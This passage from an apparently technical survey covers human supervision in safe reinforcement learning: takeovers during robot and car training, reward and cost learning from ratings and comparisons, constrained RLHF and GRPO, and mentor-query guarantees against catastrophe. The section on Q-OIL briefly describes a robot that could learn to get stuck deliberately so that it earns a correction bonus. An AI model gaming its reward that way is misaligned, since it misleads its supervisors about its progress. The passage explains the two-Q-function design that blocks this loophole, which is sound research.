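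Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 2.8 hours, though the paper gives "approximately two hours". The policy behaved almost randomly at first, so the driver had to take over frequently during the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes. Takeovers then became less frequent but rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route alone, and it later drove a second route that it had not trained on.

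This shows that a person can supervise such training on real roads. The paper also concludes that safety costs were low, but for the real vehicle it reports only takeovers and driving performance, not collisions or near misses. Even 2.8 hours without an accident would only rule out, with 95% confidence, accident rates above about one per hour.

### How good human corrections are

In the *Q-OIL* study, eight people familiar with remote robot operation supervised HIL-SERL on three simulated manipulation tasks. Their 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and they controlled about a fifth of them.

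To score the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its Q-function as an estimate of Q*. When the only reward comes at the end, an action that leads to the goal in n steps is worth about γⁿ. Its value can therefore be converted back into a number of steps, which gives the score

suboptimality = n(s, a) / n(s, a*),

where a* is the best action. A perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations scored 1.91 on average, and corrections scored 3.16. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from the goal, a correction with the average score would leave it about 63 steps away. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started.

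The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. This is a serious problem for methods that treat a takeover as a preference for the human's action, since many of those preferences would be wrong. The final policies also tended to choose actions with higher estimated values than the human's. Sometimes they had learned a different solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. But the estimates come from a trained network and may be too low for solutions the robot rarely tried.

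The participants also intervened at different moments than typical simulated experts do. In RLIF's simulations, the expert reacts to a single bad action. In *Q-OIL*, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, but its progress had stalled over the preceding steps. The study's protocol may have contributed to this, since participants took over when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. People protecting a real wine glass might well intervene for other reasons.

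The paper's proposed algorithm treats corrections as hints about where to explore. It gives each corrected step a bonus b, but uses two Q-functions to stop the bonus from spreading:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The robot chooses its actions using Q_opt. The future value comes from Q_task, which never includes the bonus. With a single Q-function, the robot could learn from the bonus to get stuck in order to be helped.

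In one test, a supervisor trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials after 17 takeovers. A comparison method that combined RL with imitation of the corrections never completed the task, even after 36 takeovers.

### Late and unreliable corrections

A skilful correction can still come too late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised cars in a simple traffic simulator. The experts sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

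The paper proposes learning from delayed intervention (LfDI), an imitation-learning method that takes lateness into account:

1. After a takeover, the expert rates how far things had gone, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had happened or that she could no longer prevent.
2. The algorithm compares stretches of driving. If a stretch led to a takeover, it must have been worse than one that the expert let pass when she was equally tolerant or stricter.
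3. From these comparisons, and from expert actions with added noise, it learns a cost for each state and action.
4. It trains the policy to imitate the expert where she acted and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

The table shows the share of test runs that ended in failure, meaning that the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Environment | LfDI | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
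| Highway | 34% | 85% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% |

On the highway, LfDI also learned from extra runs without supervision, in which the car could crash. Without these runs, its failure rate was 50%. It also needed the experts to rate how late they took over, since less accurate labels raised the failure rate to 58%.

To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid that people could not control, with a trained policy as the expert. They gave HG-DAgger prompt and late interventions in sets of equal size. Its failure measure rose from 2.1 with short delays to 6.7 with long ones.

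Other researchers try to estimate which corrections to trust. SiLRI does this for each state and *BEE* for each action dimension. On BEE's phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections differed by a factor of about three across the robot arm's seven joints.

The researchers tested BEE on three real tasks and one simulated one. It averaged a 91% success rate, with people controlling 31% of training steps. RLT, a rival method that does not estimate reliability, averaged 58%, with people controlling 49%. When the researchers replaced BEE's separate bounds with a single bound per state, the modified version did equally well at plugging in a phone charger but much worse at hanging up a bag of snacks. This is a fairer test of separate bounds than the direct comparison with SiLRI, which started with an untrained policy and never succeeded.

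Copying corrections could even make a good robot worse. The large model behind BEE plugged in the charger in 90% of trials before further training with DAgger, but in only 63% afterward.

### Whether to keep the person

Supervising training takes a lot of human attention, and three recent systems try to replace most of it. The simplest, Liu's AutoSERL, derives its interventions from a single demonstration. During training, a window slides along the recorded path. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system steers it back, unless this would undo progress. If the gripper stalls near the object for 20 steps, the system retreats to a marked point and replays part of the recording. These interventions end once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of them.

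After 8 to 35 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of five insertion and hanging tasks. The same learner, given 20 demonstrations but no interventions, succeeded in at most 20 trials. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL. A person still has to record the demonstration, mark the recovery points and label successes. The system avoids obstacles because the recorded path keeps clear of them, so it has little protection if an obstacle moves.

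*UniIntervene* describes a system that learns when to intervene. It estimates the task's progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares each recent gain ΔV with an expected gain ε:

R = (1 − V) Σ γᵢ(ε − ΔVᵢ)

The sum covers the last few steps, with smaller weights γᵢ for older steps. If V is 0.3, ε is 0.02 and the robot has made no progress for five steps, R is 0.07 before this weighting. When R is high enough, the system looks up a similar situation from an earlier takeover, picks a promising state that followed it and steers the robot towards a state like that one.

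Across five tasks, this system succeeded in 88 of 100 trials, compared with 81 for HIL-SERL. Chance could explain that difference, but the human share of training steps fell substantially, from 34% to 15%. However, the trigger measures progress, so a robot carrying a glass quickly towards the edge of a table may appear to be doing well. The paper acknowledges that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

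The successor described in *UniIntervene++* reduced the human share to 0.77%, but automated helpers still controlled about 55% of the training steps. Without one of these helpers, a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects, success fell to zero on both tasks tested. Much of the expertise that an operator would have supplied during training therefore went into this program. The remaining human takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the robot could enter unsafe states, so the person's role was largely to keep the robot safe.

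Automated help can also fail in ways a person would notice immediately. When the researchers tested AutoSERL on moving a ring, the gripper closed without catching it. AutoSERL returned the empty gripper to the recorded path and continued as if it held the ring. Across the researchers' five tasks, people had to control 14% of AutoSERL's training steps.

*BEE* argues the opposite, that human corrections are "indispensable" because free exploration costs too much on real robots. Its operator stepped in when the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from, mostly during precise contact. These takeovers made up 12% to 65% of training steps on the real tasks. Automation seems to work well when designers can describe the useful recoveries in advance or learn them from earlier takeovers. None of these experiments shows that a robot can train safely around fragile objects or people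 after the supervisor has left.

### Simulated experts and uncounted accidents

The experiments differ in who intervened and whether anyone counted harm:

| Experiment | Who intervened | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simulator | People | Collisions during training and testing |
| Li and colleagues, real vehicle | A human driver | None, only takeovers and driving performance |
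| Zhu and colleagues, driving | People | Crashes and other driving failures after training |
| Zhu and colleagues, humanoid | A trained policy | Early ends to runs after training |
| Cai and colleagues | Students, or a trained network in separate runs | Safety cost during training, but not in the comparison of methods |
| *Q-OIL* | People, or a simulated expert in separate runs | None, only task performance and human effort |
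| *BEE* | People | None, only task success and human effort |
| *UniIntervene++* | Automated helpers and people | None, only task success and human effort |

The driving experiments of Cai and colleagues show that results from a simulated expert can be misleading. All six rival interactive methods learned less from people than from a trained network, even though the human expert drove better, reaching the destination in 95% of tests compared with the network's 83%. HACO's success rate was 36% with the network but 11% with students, although the students controlled 63% of the training steps and the network only 26%. The network followed a fixed rule for taking over, while the students may have been less consistent.

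Simulated experts can also change which method looks best. *Q-OIL* compared six methods on two simulated tasks, first with four people supervising and then with several kinds of simulated expert. A simulated expert that reacted to individual bad actions favoured HG-DAgger more than human supervision did. One that reacted to stalled progress produced exactly the same ranking as human supervision.

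Even this more realistic expert predicted individual takeovers poorly. On data it had not seen, it identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, and only 18% of its predicted interventions were correct. That may be accurate enough to rank methods by task success, but it is much too inaccurate to estimate accident rates, since a single missed takeover can cause a catastrophe.

Studies with real people are also hard to interpret if they report only takeovers, because a falling takeover rate may mean that the robot has become safer or that the supervisor has become more trusting or less attentive. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to wait longer before taking over as the policy improves, because they increasingly trust it to recover from small mistakes. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they also record collisions, near misses and how late each takeover came.

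## Rewards and constraints learned from expert judgements

An expert can also teach a robot by judging its behaviour rather than operating its controls. She can press a button marked "good" or "bad", pick the better of two video clips, or mark a run as unsafe. An algorithm then turns these judgements into a reward to maximise or a cost to limit, which requires an assumption about what she meant by them.

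### Three readings of "good"

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a system that learns a model Ĥ(s, a) of the rating a human trainer would give to action a in state s. TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes such a rating as roughly the action's Q-value under the policy the trainer has in mind. On this reading, the rating doesn't depend on how well the agent currently behaves.

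*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) showed that people's ratings of an action depend on how the learner has been behaving. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells, rating each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly for one group, passably for another and well for a third. In the third round, it took the same passable route for every group. The average rating for the first step of that route was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if passably and −10.8 if well.

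The researchers therefore propose reading a rating as a comment on the current policy π. Their algorithm, COACH, takes it as an estimate of the advantage,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

which measures how much better the action is than what the robot usually does. As the robot adopts a good action, its advantage shrinks to zero, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it. The dog experiment doesn't fit this model exactly, however. A dog that repeats its usual passable route has an advantage of zero, yet people scolded it, perhaps because they expected it to have improved.

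Policy shaping, a method from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, reads "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. If the expert's labels are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "rights" than "wrongs", the probability that it is a right action is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

The robot multiplies the resulting policy by the one it has learned from its own rewards.

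Suppose the kitchen robot slows down near the dishwasher door while carrying a glass. The expert has praised this before with four quick presses of "good", but this time she presses once. TAMER has added up the earlier presses, so it predicts a rating of 4 for slowing down. It predicts 3 for keeping up speed, which she has praised in similar places. TAMER's step size is 0.5, COACH's is 1, and policy shaping assumes C = 0.6.

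| Method | Before the new "good" | After it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Predicted rating for slowing down: 4 | 2.5, so the robot now prefers to keep up speed |
| COACH | Probability of slowing down: 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Policy shaping | Probability that slowing down is right: 0.84 | 0.88 |

TAMER treats the single press as a rating of 1, so her praise makes the robot abandon the behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same effect on a real robot, which they had trained with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball. After one more reward for staying still, it drove forward.

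With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers. Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. It learned fastest when the feedback was frequent and correct, and it performed about as well as or better than an agent without feedback even when only 55% of the labels were correct. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that later researchers validated policy shaping with human trainers.

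All three methods are weak on safety because they combine feedback about safety and task performance in one signal. An expert may press "bad" because the robot is too slow or because it nearly broke a glass. TAMER and COACH let her give a stronger rating for the glass, but both ratings are still on the same scale.

### Choosing between two clips

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, note that people are less consistent when they give numbers than when they give simple binary answers. Preference learning avoids numbers by asking which of two clips is better. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that a reward model predicts for clips A and B, the probability that the expert prefers A is

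P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

Suppose the model gives a careful clip a total reward of 3 and a hurried one a total of 2. It predicts that the expert will choose the careful clip with probability 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to her choice, so it is 0.31 if she chooses the careful clip and 1.31 if she chooses the hurried one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total loss over all her choices. The robot then learns to maximise the learned reward.

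The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 10 to every clip's total would not change the model's predictions. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is worse than another, but not whether both are acceptable or both are dangerous.

### One model for many kinds of input

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same idea to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each input as a choice from a set of options, in which better options are more likely but not certain. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, then

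P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summing over all c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With two clips and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Other inputs need more interpretation:

| Input | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
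|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | That path |
| Push on the arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Emergency stop | Press it or do nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on |
| "Keep off the rug" | Other instructions | Any path that fits the instruction |
| "Good" or "bad" | Those two words | The robot's path, or the path she expected |
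| A reward function written by an engineer | Other reward functions | What the robot does in training under each one |

The robot uses these probabilities to update its beliefs about the reward. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that the expert cares about the glass, so carrying on is worth −2, or that she doesn't, so carrying on is worth 1. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases. With β = 1, she would press the stop with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If she presses it, the robot's belief that she cares about the glass rises from 50% to 77%. With β = 3, it would rise to 95%.

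Since every input has the same form, a robot can combine several by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent given the reward. It can also choose which kind of input to ask for. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later. The person's choice of input also carries information. If she stopped the robot when she could have nudged its arm, the whole plan was probably bad.

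### What happens if the model of the person is wrong

All these inferences depend on assumptions about the expert. If the expert cannot reach the top shelf, she never demonstrates putting plates there. A robot that assumes she could have reached it may conclude that she dislikes the top shelf. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the expert can produce a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

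*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who goes to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that models her as noisily rational infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. The paper compares several kinds of irrationality and finds that using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself. With the correct model, an irrational person's behaviour was sometimes more informative about the reward than a rational person's.

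Small errors in the robot's model of human behaviour can in principle cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof makes this person differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

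Their second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that the logarithm of the probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ. Roughly, once a rising reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Then

E[‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it, and c measures how strongly curved the function is. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving D halves the bound. Hong and colleagues point out that even simple navigation problems can violate the assumption.

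*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sounds more pessimistic than the work of Hong and colleagues. It finds that the noisily rational model tolerates many kinds of error and that a model of perfect rationality tolerates none, but no standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about how the environment works. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward, while this paper examines whether that reward still leads to the right behaviour.

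The second question matters more for safety. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward, such as an error about wine glasses, so their theorem does not limit how badly a robot may behave in a new kitchen.

### A separate limit for danger

Even an accurate reward can make it hard to see how much danger the robot accepts in exchange for speed. Suppose the robot can work carefully, loading 10 plates per evening without breaking anything, or hurry, loading 14 plates but breaking a glass every other evening. If each plate adds 1 to the reward and each breakage subtracts w, hurrying earns a higher reward when 14 − 0.5w exceeds 10, which means when w is below 8. An expert who compares clips influences w without seeing it. She may favour careful clips most of the time and still produce a reward with w = 7, under which the robot always hurries.

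In a constrained MDP, she states the limit directly, for example ξ = 0.1 breakages per evening, and the Lagrange multiplier λ takes the place of w. After each round of practice, the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − ξ)),

where V_c is the breakage rate in that round and η is a step size. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η = 1. The robot hurries, so V_c is 0.5 and λ rises by 0.4 per round. After about 20 rounds λ reaches 8, and working carefully becomes the better choice. Then V_c is 0 and λ falls by 0.1 per round until the robot hurries again. Over time there are four careful rounds for every hurried one, which gives exactly 0.1 breakages per evening and 10.8 plates.

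The algorithm uses the multiplier to find the exchange rate, but the robot has to break glasses in the process. If each round lasts ten evenings, the robot breaks about 100 glasses in the first 20 rounds. The limit also holds only on average over many rounds, since the robot exceeds it in every round in which it hurries.

### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

This method still needs a cost function. Chirra and colleagues assume that engineers know the task reward and that an evaluator can recognise danger. The system cuts a run into segments, and the evaluator watches it and marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The algorithm then has to work out which steps were responsible.

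The obvious approach is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these probabilities over the segment. Over 1,000 steps, however, even a probability of 0.99 per step gives a product of about 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. The researchers instead give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the individual steps. The best possible classifier estimates

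p_safe(s, a) = d_safe(s, a) / (d_safe(s, a) + d_unsafe(s, a)),

where the two densities measure how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. The algorithm gives a step a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half.

Suppose the robot stands at the sink in 40 safe segments and in 60 unsafe ones, because the glasses it later breaks are often near the sink. The estimate is 0.4, so standing at the sink counts as unsafe although it harms nothing. If the labels are correct, a truly unsafe step never counts as safe, because it never appears in a safe segment. The learned cost therefore never underestimates the true cost, and any policy that respects the limit under the learned cost also respects it under the true one. This guarantee also requires the labels to cover every state and the classifier to be ideal, which a network trained on limited data may not be.

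To reduce the number of labels needed, the system requests them only for runs with enough states that the evaluator has not seen. These requests become less frequent as the robot's behaviour settles.

The researchers tested the method in 11 simulated environments. In seven of them, it came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. A simulated walking robot scored 2,784, compared with 2,947 when the cost was known, and broke its speed limit in only 0.05% of steps. A simulated car that had to drive in circles scored 9.4, compared with 14.3, probably in part because of excessive caution.

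Some tasks needed a label for every step. In the driving scenarios, the untrained policy was so dangerous that almost any longer segment would have been labelled unsafe, and the classifier would have learned nothing from those labels. A script generated all the labels from the true cost function, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when human evaluators make mistakes. If an evaluator regularly overlooks one kind of danger, the classifier learns to classify that danger as safe.

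### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Chatbot developers face a similar trade-off, because an answer can be both helpful and harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, people judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two.

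A cost limit needs a zero point, which comparisons cannot supply. Safe RLHF therefore also has annotators label each answer as harmful or harmless, and trains the cost model to give harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The limit applies to the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −1 could offset one with a cost of 9.

More recently, expert judgement has also entered training through rubrics, which list what a good answer should or shouldn't contain and give points for each item. Physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) describes a training method in which a language model checks each answer against a rubric and the score becomes the reward. In that work, language models also drafted the rubrics from reference answers, so any expert influence on them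 was indirect.

Rubrics let experts state their reasons, which a comparison doesn't reveal. But adding up the points again hides the trade-off between criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising an emergency call, 9 for a good explanation and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that does all three scores 11, more than the 10 for an answer that only advises the call. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, mention a similar case in which a reward model rates politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and adds the four scores with equal weights.

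The alternative is to treat the dangerous dose as a constraint, for example by allowing it in at most 1% of answers. Girgis and colleagues show that this can go wrong in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines whether training makes that kind of answer more or less likely.

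Suppose the reward and the constraint each have a weight of 0.5. The algorithm can combine the two signals before it standardises them, or standardise each one first:

| Rubric score | Breaks the rule | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0 | Yes | −1.09 | −1 |
| 10 | No | 1.09 | 1 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.90 | 0 |

If the algorithm combines rubric scores and violations before standardising them, it strongly reinforces the helpful answer that breaks the rule. The scores vary ten times as much as the violations in this group, so the constraint has only a tenth of the intended influence. Raising the multiplier would eventually correct this, but the effect of each change depends on how much the scores vary. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the two separately before combining them. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and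 a mathematical reasoning task, their method stayed closer to the specified limits while maintaining or improving task performance.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

In the method of Chirra and colleagues, the robot has to do something dangerous before anyone can label it. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes ReQueST, a system that asks about imagined behaviour instead. It first learns a model of the environment from existing recordings, such as random runs or safe demonstrations. It then generates four kinds of imagined run for the user to rate:

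- runs on which several reward models disagree, since her answer will be most informative there
- runs with a high predicted reward, to catch cases where the reward model is wrongly enthusiastic
- runs with a low predicted reward, which are likely to include dangers
- runs unlike any she has seen

Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the robot uses it to plan its actions in the real environment. In one test, a simulated agent had to avoid a trap that it would rarely have reached during ordinary training. ReQueST learned where the trap was from imagined runs, and the agent never crashed into it. The users in these tests were also simulated.

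*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, DROPJ, with real people. A person drives a car inside a learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes mistakes. She then views pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If exactly one is safe, the system automatically marks it as preferred, and if both are, she chooses the better one.

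The expert's reasons affect how strongly each comparison counts. In ordinary preference learning, the target probability for the preferred clip is 1. DROPJ uses 1 only when the expert chose the clip for safety reasons, and 0.75 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training with that target keeps widening the gap between the two clips' total rewards.

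The researchers compared DROPJ with several other methods in a racing game, where the danger was driving onto the grass:

- With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes to answer, DROPJ drove on the grass significantly less than the same method without reasons. It also earned less reward because it slowed down for bends.
- Giving reasons added about half a second to each comparison.
- ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing for every imagined clip, or about four hours for 75 clips. In DROPJ, five minutes of driving supplied all the clips.
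- A standard RL agent that practised in the game itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

Wrong answers about style harmed DROPJ's performance much less than wrong answers about danger. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe reduced its reward only slightly, and it still almost never touched the grass. Corrupting 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip made its performance collapse. Fortunately, two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only about 2% of the safety-related pairs that both answered, compared with 23% of the others.

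The paper also offers a proof that DROPJ's reward models prioritise safety, but it shows only that safety-related answers influence training more strongly when the model is uncertain. It doesn't establish a limit on how often the car will leave the road. DROPJ still has a single reward, and if both clips are unsafe the target is 0.5, the same as for two equally good clips. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the researchers gave each danger its own weight. Lowering the weight for collisions also increased the number of potholes hit, because collisions pushed the car into them.

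Simulating danger still involves some real danger, because a learned simulator can show hazards such as grass or broken glass accurately only if its training recordings contain something similar. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled accidents, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. For their experiments, they recorded 600 episodes in the original game, some with deliberate mistakes. DROPJ's training therefore avoided unsafe states only if these recordings are not counted.

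### When an expert's constraints conflict

An expert can also state constraints directly. CeRAI's *Human-in-the-loop for Safe and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a project description, proposes treating the person as a "constraint provider" and lists five questions that such a system has to answer:

- How can it turn what she says into mathematical constraints?
- How should she provide them so that the robot needs as little exploration as possible?
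- How can anyone tell whether the constraints can all be met?
- How should the robot balance immediate actions against improving its policy?
- How can it reuse an existing solution when she adds a constraint?

The third question is the most basic, because constraints that are reasonable alone can still conflict. Suppose the expert allows an average of at most 0.1 breakages per evening and wants the robot to leave dishes unwashed on at most one evening in ten. If the robot works carefully, it breaks nothing but fails to finish on half of all evenings. If it hurries, it always finishes but breaks an average of 0.5 glasses per evening. Hurrying on a share p of evenings gives an average of 0.5p breakages per evening and leaves dishes unwashed on a share 0.5(1 − p) of evenings. The first limit requires p to be at most 0.2 and the second requires it to be at least 0.8, so no value of p satisfies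 both.

If the kitchen's dynamics are known and the number of states is finite, such conflicts can be checked for before training with a linear program, because expected costs, like intervention rates, are linear in the policy's visitation distribution. Solving it either finds a policy that meets every limit or proves that none exists.

A robot that is still learning cannot run this check reliably. In the example, the two rates always add up to 0.5 while the limits add up to 0.2, so the sum of the multipliers keeps rising by at least 0.3 per round. The robot can't easily tell this from the early stage of a solvable problem, when the multipliers also rise because it hasn't yet found a good policy. If the algorithm scales the weights to add up to 1, as Girgis and colleagues do, the weight on the task can shrink towards zero. The robot may then stop trying to load plates and still break its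 limits.

The expert is the obvious person to ask which limit to relax, but when the system asks may affect how useful her answer is. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people shared a space with a moving robot and judged how it behaved around them. Volunteered feedback better reflected how safe people felt than requested feedback did. But an expert can volunteer warnings only about dangers she has noticed, and a robot that waits for her warning may reach an unfamiliar situation before she gives it.

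## Asking the expert for help: guarantees against catastrophe

An expert who waits for the robot to ask for help does not have to watch it. Theorists usually call her the mentor, and she answers with the action she would take herself. For this to work, the robot must ask before it makes serious mistakes, without asking all the time. Several papers prove that a robot can do both under certain assumptions about the mentor and the environment.

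### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Learning theorists usually judge an algorithm by its regret, the gap between the total reward of a reference policy and that of the agent. They count the algorithm as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, because the average regret per step then goes to zero. For example, if total regret is √T, it is 10 after 100 steps (0.1 per step) and 100 after 10,000 steps (0.01 per step). This standard is reasonable if each unit of regret is a broken glass, but not if each unit is a house fire, because the agent would have caused 100 fires by step 10,000.

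When harm is irreversible, an agent should be judged by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If that chance is 0.999 per step, the agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues therefore make this product the objective. Each round of their model works as follows:

1. The agent observes an input xₜ, such as a description of the glass and the space around it.
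2. It either chooses an action yₜ or queries the mentor. If it queries, she shows it her action π^m(xₜ), and the agent takes that action.
3. The round has a payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before.

The agent never observes the payoffs. In real life, too, people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Everything the agent learns comes from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the difference between two products:

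R_T = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π^m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

If the mentor's actions would avoid catastrophe throughout the run with probability 0.99 and the agent's with probability 0.96, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of rounds with a query to approach zero as the run length T grows. The designer chooses T in advance and makes the agent more cautious for longer runs, but risk already taken during a run remains.

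### Learning from similar situations

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs, since it will rarely see exactly the same input twice. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that her action for one input is nearly as safe as her own choice for a similar one:

|μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L is the most that the risk can increase per unit of distance when advice for one input is used on the other. Suppose the mentor has shown the robot how to grip a glass 3 millimetres thick. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, using the same grip on a 2.8-millimetre glass adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

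An assumption like this is necessary. Without it, a single deviation from the mentor's policy could be catastrophic even in a situation that looked familiar, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

The first theorem shows that, even with local generalisation, any algorithm whose share of queries goes to zero has worst-case expected regret that approaches 1 as T grows. This means there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them, as well as L, in advance.

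The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other is also safe at the section's edges, but in the middle it carries a small risk, the largest that local generalisation allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation, so a query in one section gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them.

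Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 10,000 queries over 100 million steps, in an environment with a million sections. At most 1% of the sections contain a query. In the rest, the agent guesses wrong about half the time, so it makes nearly 50 million wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds, on average, a one in four million risk of catastrophe. The chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is then about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

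If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that an agent that always guessed wrong would still survive with probability at least about 61%. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T.

### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The construction works because the mentor's policy can become more complicated without limit. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a set that the agent knows and that satisfies one of two standard conditions from learning theory.

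One condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*. It is defined by a game in which an opponent picks each input, the learner guesses the action, and the opponent then reveals the right one. At least one policy in the set must match all the revealed actions. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force even the best learner to make. With 1,024 possible policies it is at most 10, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with each mistake.

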